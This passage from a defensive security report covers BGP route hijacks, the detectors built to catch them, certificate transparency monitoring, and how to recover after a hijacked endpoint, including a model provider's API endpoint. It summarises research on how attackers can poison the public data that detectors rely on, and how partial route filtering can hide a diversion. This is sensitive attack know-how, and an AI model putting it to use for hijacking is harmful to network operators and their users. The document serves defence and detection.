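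Both learn what is normal from public records, which attackers can corrupt by making false announcements beforehand. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (Giaconia, Tran and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 attackers who each tried to hijack all of the internet's 80,000-plus networks without alerting DFOH. Over 100 attackers succeeded against more than 80% of networks, while 400 succeeded against fewer than 40%. About 57% of the attackers needed at most two false links, and 15% needed none because they relied on DFOH's existing errors.

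Ten false announcements were usually enough to raise BEAM's detection threshold by about 5%, which let an attacker hijack another 10% of prefixes unnoticed, though that test covered only five attackers. All of these results come from simulations, but they are a good reason not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a route is genuine.

Private monitoring helped little in the same study. A network knows its real neighbours, so it can detect a false link to itself. When 1,000 randomly chosen networks checked for such links, they found fewer than 3% of the false links, and even the best choice of networks found only a little over 20%. But a company watching only its own addresses has an easier task. Hetzner can compare every announcement of its blocks with its own router settings, which false announcements don't change.

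*From Topology to Behavioral Semantics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes BGPShield, a system that uses a language model to help recognise unusual routes. BGPShield writes a description of each network, including its owner, country, size and neighbours. The language model turns each description into a list of numbers, which BGPShield uses to compare the networks in the old and new paths. If a smaller block of addresses appears within a larger one, BGPShield treats the path to the larger block as the old path, which suits a hijack like the one in August.

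BGPShield detected all 16 reported incidents in the test, which dated from 2008 to 2025, whereas BEAM detected 81%. Three of the incidents happened after the release of the language models BGPShield uses, so they can't have been in the models' training data. On average, fewer than 5% of BGPShield's alarms were false. It can add a new network in one second, while BEAM needs an average of 65 hours of retraining.

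Sixteen incidents is a small sample, however. A detector that catches only 83% of hijacks would have about a 5% chance of catching 16 in a row (0.83¹⁶). The sample also includes only incidents that somebody had already noticed. BGPShield sets its threshold from the previous hour's changes, so attackers might be able to raise it as they did BEAM's.

### Hijacks that partial ROV makes harder to see

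When only some networks reject Invalid routes, a hijack can divert a network's traffic without appearing in that network's routing table. *Risk of Stealthy BGP Hijacking under Incomplete Adoption of Route Origin Validation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains this with seven networks. A, B, C, D and E are connected in a line, F is connected to C, and G is connected to F. E holds a block of addresses, and G falsely announces a smaller block inside it. B and D reject Invalid routes, but C doesn't.

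1. G's false route reaches C through F, and C accepts it.
2. B rejects the false route, so A, which gets its routes from B, never receives it.
3. A sends a packet to an address in the smaller block. It has only E's genuine route, so it hands the packet to B, which passes it to C.
4. C has both routes and follows the one for the smaller block, which leads through F to G.

A's routing table contains only the genuine route and A's provider filters correctly, but the packet still reaches the hijacker.

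Li and colleagues found a real example in February 2025. A network called SEACOM correctly rejected an Invalid route for part of an address block belonging to SingNet, in Singapore, but its traffic for those addresses still went to Innove, in the Philippines, because it passed through Telecom Italia Sparkle, which had accepted the route. The diversion was probably a mistake, since SingNet and Innove have business links through their parent companies. The researchers reported it on 10 February to Globe Telecom, which connects Innove to the rest of the internet, and last saw it ten weeks later, on 24 April.

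Comparing routing tables from different networks can reveal a diversion. A traceroute, which lists the machines a packet passes through, can confirm it from the victim's side. ROV++, a proposed extension of route origin validation, would make a network that rejects an Invalid route look for a path around the networks that carried it, or drop the traffic if there is none. Li and colleagues consider this too aggressive because it overrides normal routing. But for queries that contain keys and source code, an outage is better than delivery to an unauthorised server.

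The false route in August was Valid, so ROV didn't filter it out of routing tables. If somebody repeated the attack against Hetzner's stricter ROA, the false route would reach far fewer networks, but some victims would not see it in their own routing tables.

### What certificate logs show

Public certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in certificate transparency logs, which anyone can search. An entry contains the domain names, the issuing authority, the public key and the validity dates. The false certificate for Softaculous appeared in the logs about half an hour into the hijack, more than 11 hours before Hetzner's first correction. An alert would have given Softaculous strong evidence on the first evening that it was under attack.

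Only the domain's owner knows which certificates it requested, so the owner has to monitor new certificates for the domain. Hetzner had no reason to monitor its tenants' domain names, and the request had passed Let's Encrypt's tests. If the owner normally uses the same authority as the attacker, a false certificate can look like a routine renewal, so the alert should check whether the owner holds the private key that matches the certificate's public key.

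Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* (2026) reports a larger case in September 2026. Attackers broke into the registries for the national domains .gh, .sl and .as, changed DNS records, and obtained at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube names. The certificates appeared in the logs on 22, 25 and 27 September, and the certificate authorities had revoked all of them by 1 October. The first could therefore have been usable for up to nine days.

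Google blocked the certificates in Chrome, but other browsers and programs had to rely on revocation. The logs also contained unauthorised certificates for other well-known brands, and Google notified the brands' owners. Route monitoring would have missed this attack because the routes were correct. The logs don't reveal a diversion that needs no false certificate, such as a changed endpoint setting or undisclosed forwarding by a relay.

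### Signs that users and providers can see

| Sign | Diversions it can reveal | Diversions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The server presents a different certificate key | A false route or DNS answer, if the impostor has its own certificate | A changed endpoint setting, forwarding behind a relay, an impostor with the server's stolen key |
| Connections take longer | A distant impostor | A nearby impostor, forwarding behind a relay |
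| Requests stop reaching the provider | A hijack or changed setting, if the impostor keeps the queries | An impostor that passes queries on, copying by a relay |
| The bill is unexpectedly high | Use of a stolen key, inflated token counts | Copied queries, altered answers, stolen keys that nobody has used |
| Somebody uses a canary | Copying at any point on the path, including behind a relay | Copying by someone who ignores the canary, altered answers, a substituted model |

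A user can't easily tell a false certificate key from a legitimate new one, but the provider can. It can connect to its own endpoint from machines in many networks and check that each connection presents one of the provider's keys. Each of these probes detects a hijack only if its network follows the false route. If ten probes each had an independent 72% chance of detecting the hijack, as in August, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about three in a million (0.28¹⁰). If the hijack reached only 5% of networks, all ten would miss it about 60% of the time.

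Certificate renewals can provide a similar test at no cost. For example, one website owner traced failed renewals to a false route inside Amazon's cloud.

Latency is a weaker sign. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 1,000 kilometres further away adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip. This delay is easier to notice in the time it takes to open a connection than in a model's answer, which can take many seconds. But ordinary route changes cause similar delays, and an impostor closer than the real server can make the connection faster.

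A provider with constant traffic can notice missing requests within a minute or so, especially if it counts requests separately for each customer and network. If an impostor forwards the requests to the provider, the totals stay normal, but many customers' API keys suddenly arrive from the same unfamiliar address. A new commercial relay would look much the same, so the provider has to investigate before blocking the address.

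Billing and canaries usually take longer to reveal a diversion because they depend on what the thief does. In the Dragos study, the delay ranged from hours to more than three weeks. A daily spending alert at least avoids waiting for the monthly invoice. Canaries are still worth planting because they are the only sign in the table that can expose copying behind a relay.

### Getting traffic back and limiting the damage

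The holder of the addresses should announce the hijacked block and keep announcing it until the attacker's transit provider has blocked the false route. With a strict ROA, the holder first has to authorise the smaller block. A tenant can't announce the block, so it needs a contact at its host who answers at night. The tenant may also be able to point its domain name at a server in a different block, provided its DNS servers are outside the hijacked one. Clients then switch to the new server as their stored DNS answers expire.

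While the route is being restored, the domain's owner should ask the certificate authority to revoke the false certificate and discard the result of the domain-control test that the attacker passed. Authorities may reuse such a result for a time, so the attacker could otherwise get another certificate after the route has recovered. Restoring the route is more urgent than revocation, because programs may not check whether a certificate has been revoked.

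Exposed API keys should be cancelled immediately, but customers should start using new ones only once their traffic reaches the real server again. Otherwise they would send the new keys to the impostor too. A model provider can't see the diverted requests, but it can identify likely victims by looking for keys that are normally used all day and went unused during the hijack. This check would miss customers whose queries the impostor passed on to the provider. Softaculous also ended its customers' login sessions from the affected period and advised operators to accept API requests only from trusted addresses.

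Users need a warning before the investigation is complete. Softaculous's public report is dated 31 August. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily Austrian security summary, listed the attack on 1 September, four days after it began. A warning during the 11-hour lull would have let operators turn off updates before the second wave. It would have had to go out by email or through a site hosted elsewhere, because softaculous.com was in the hijacked block.

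The warning should give the exact times and explain what to look for. Softaculous named a file that indicated an infection and asked operators who found it to get in touch before deleting anything, to preserve evidence. After a hijack of a model endpoint, developers would also need to check every command their agents ran during that period.
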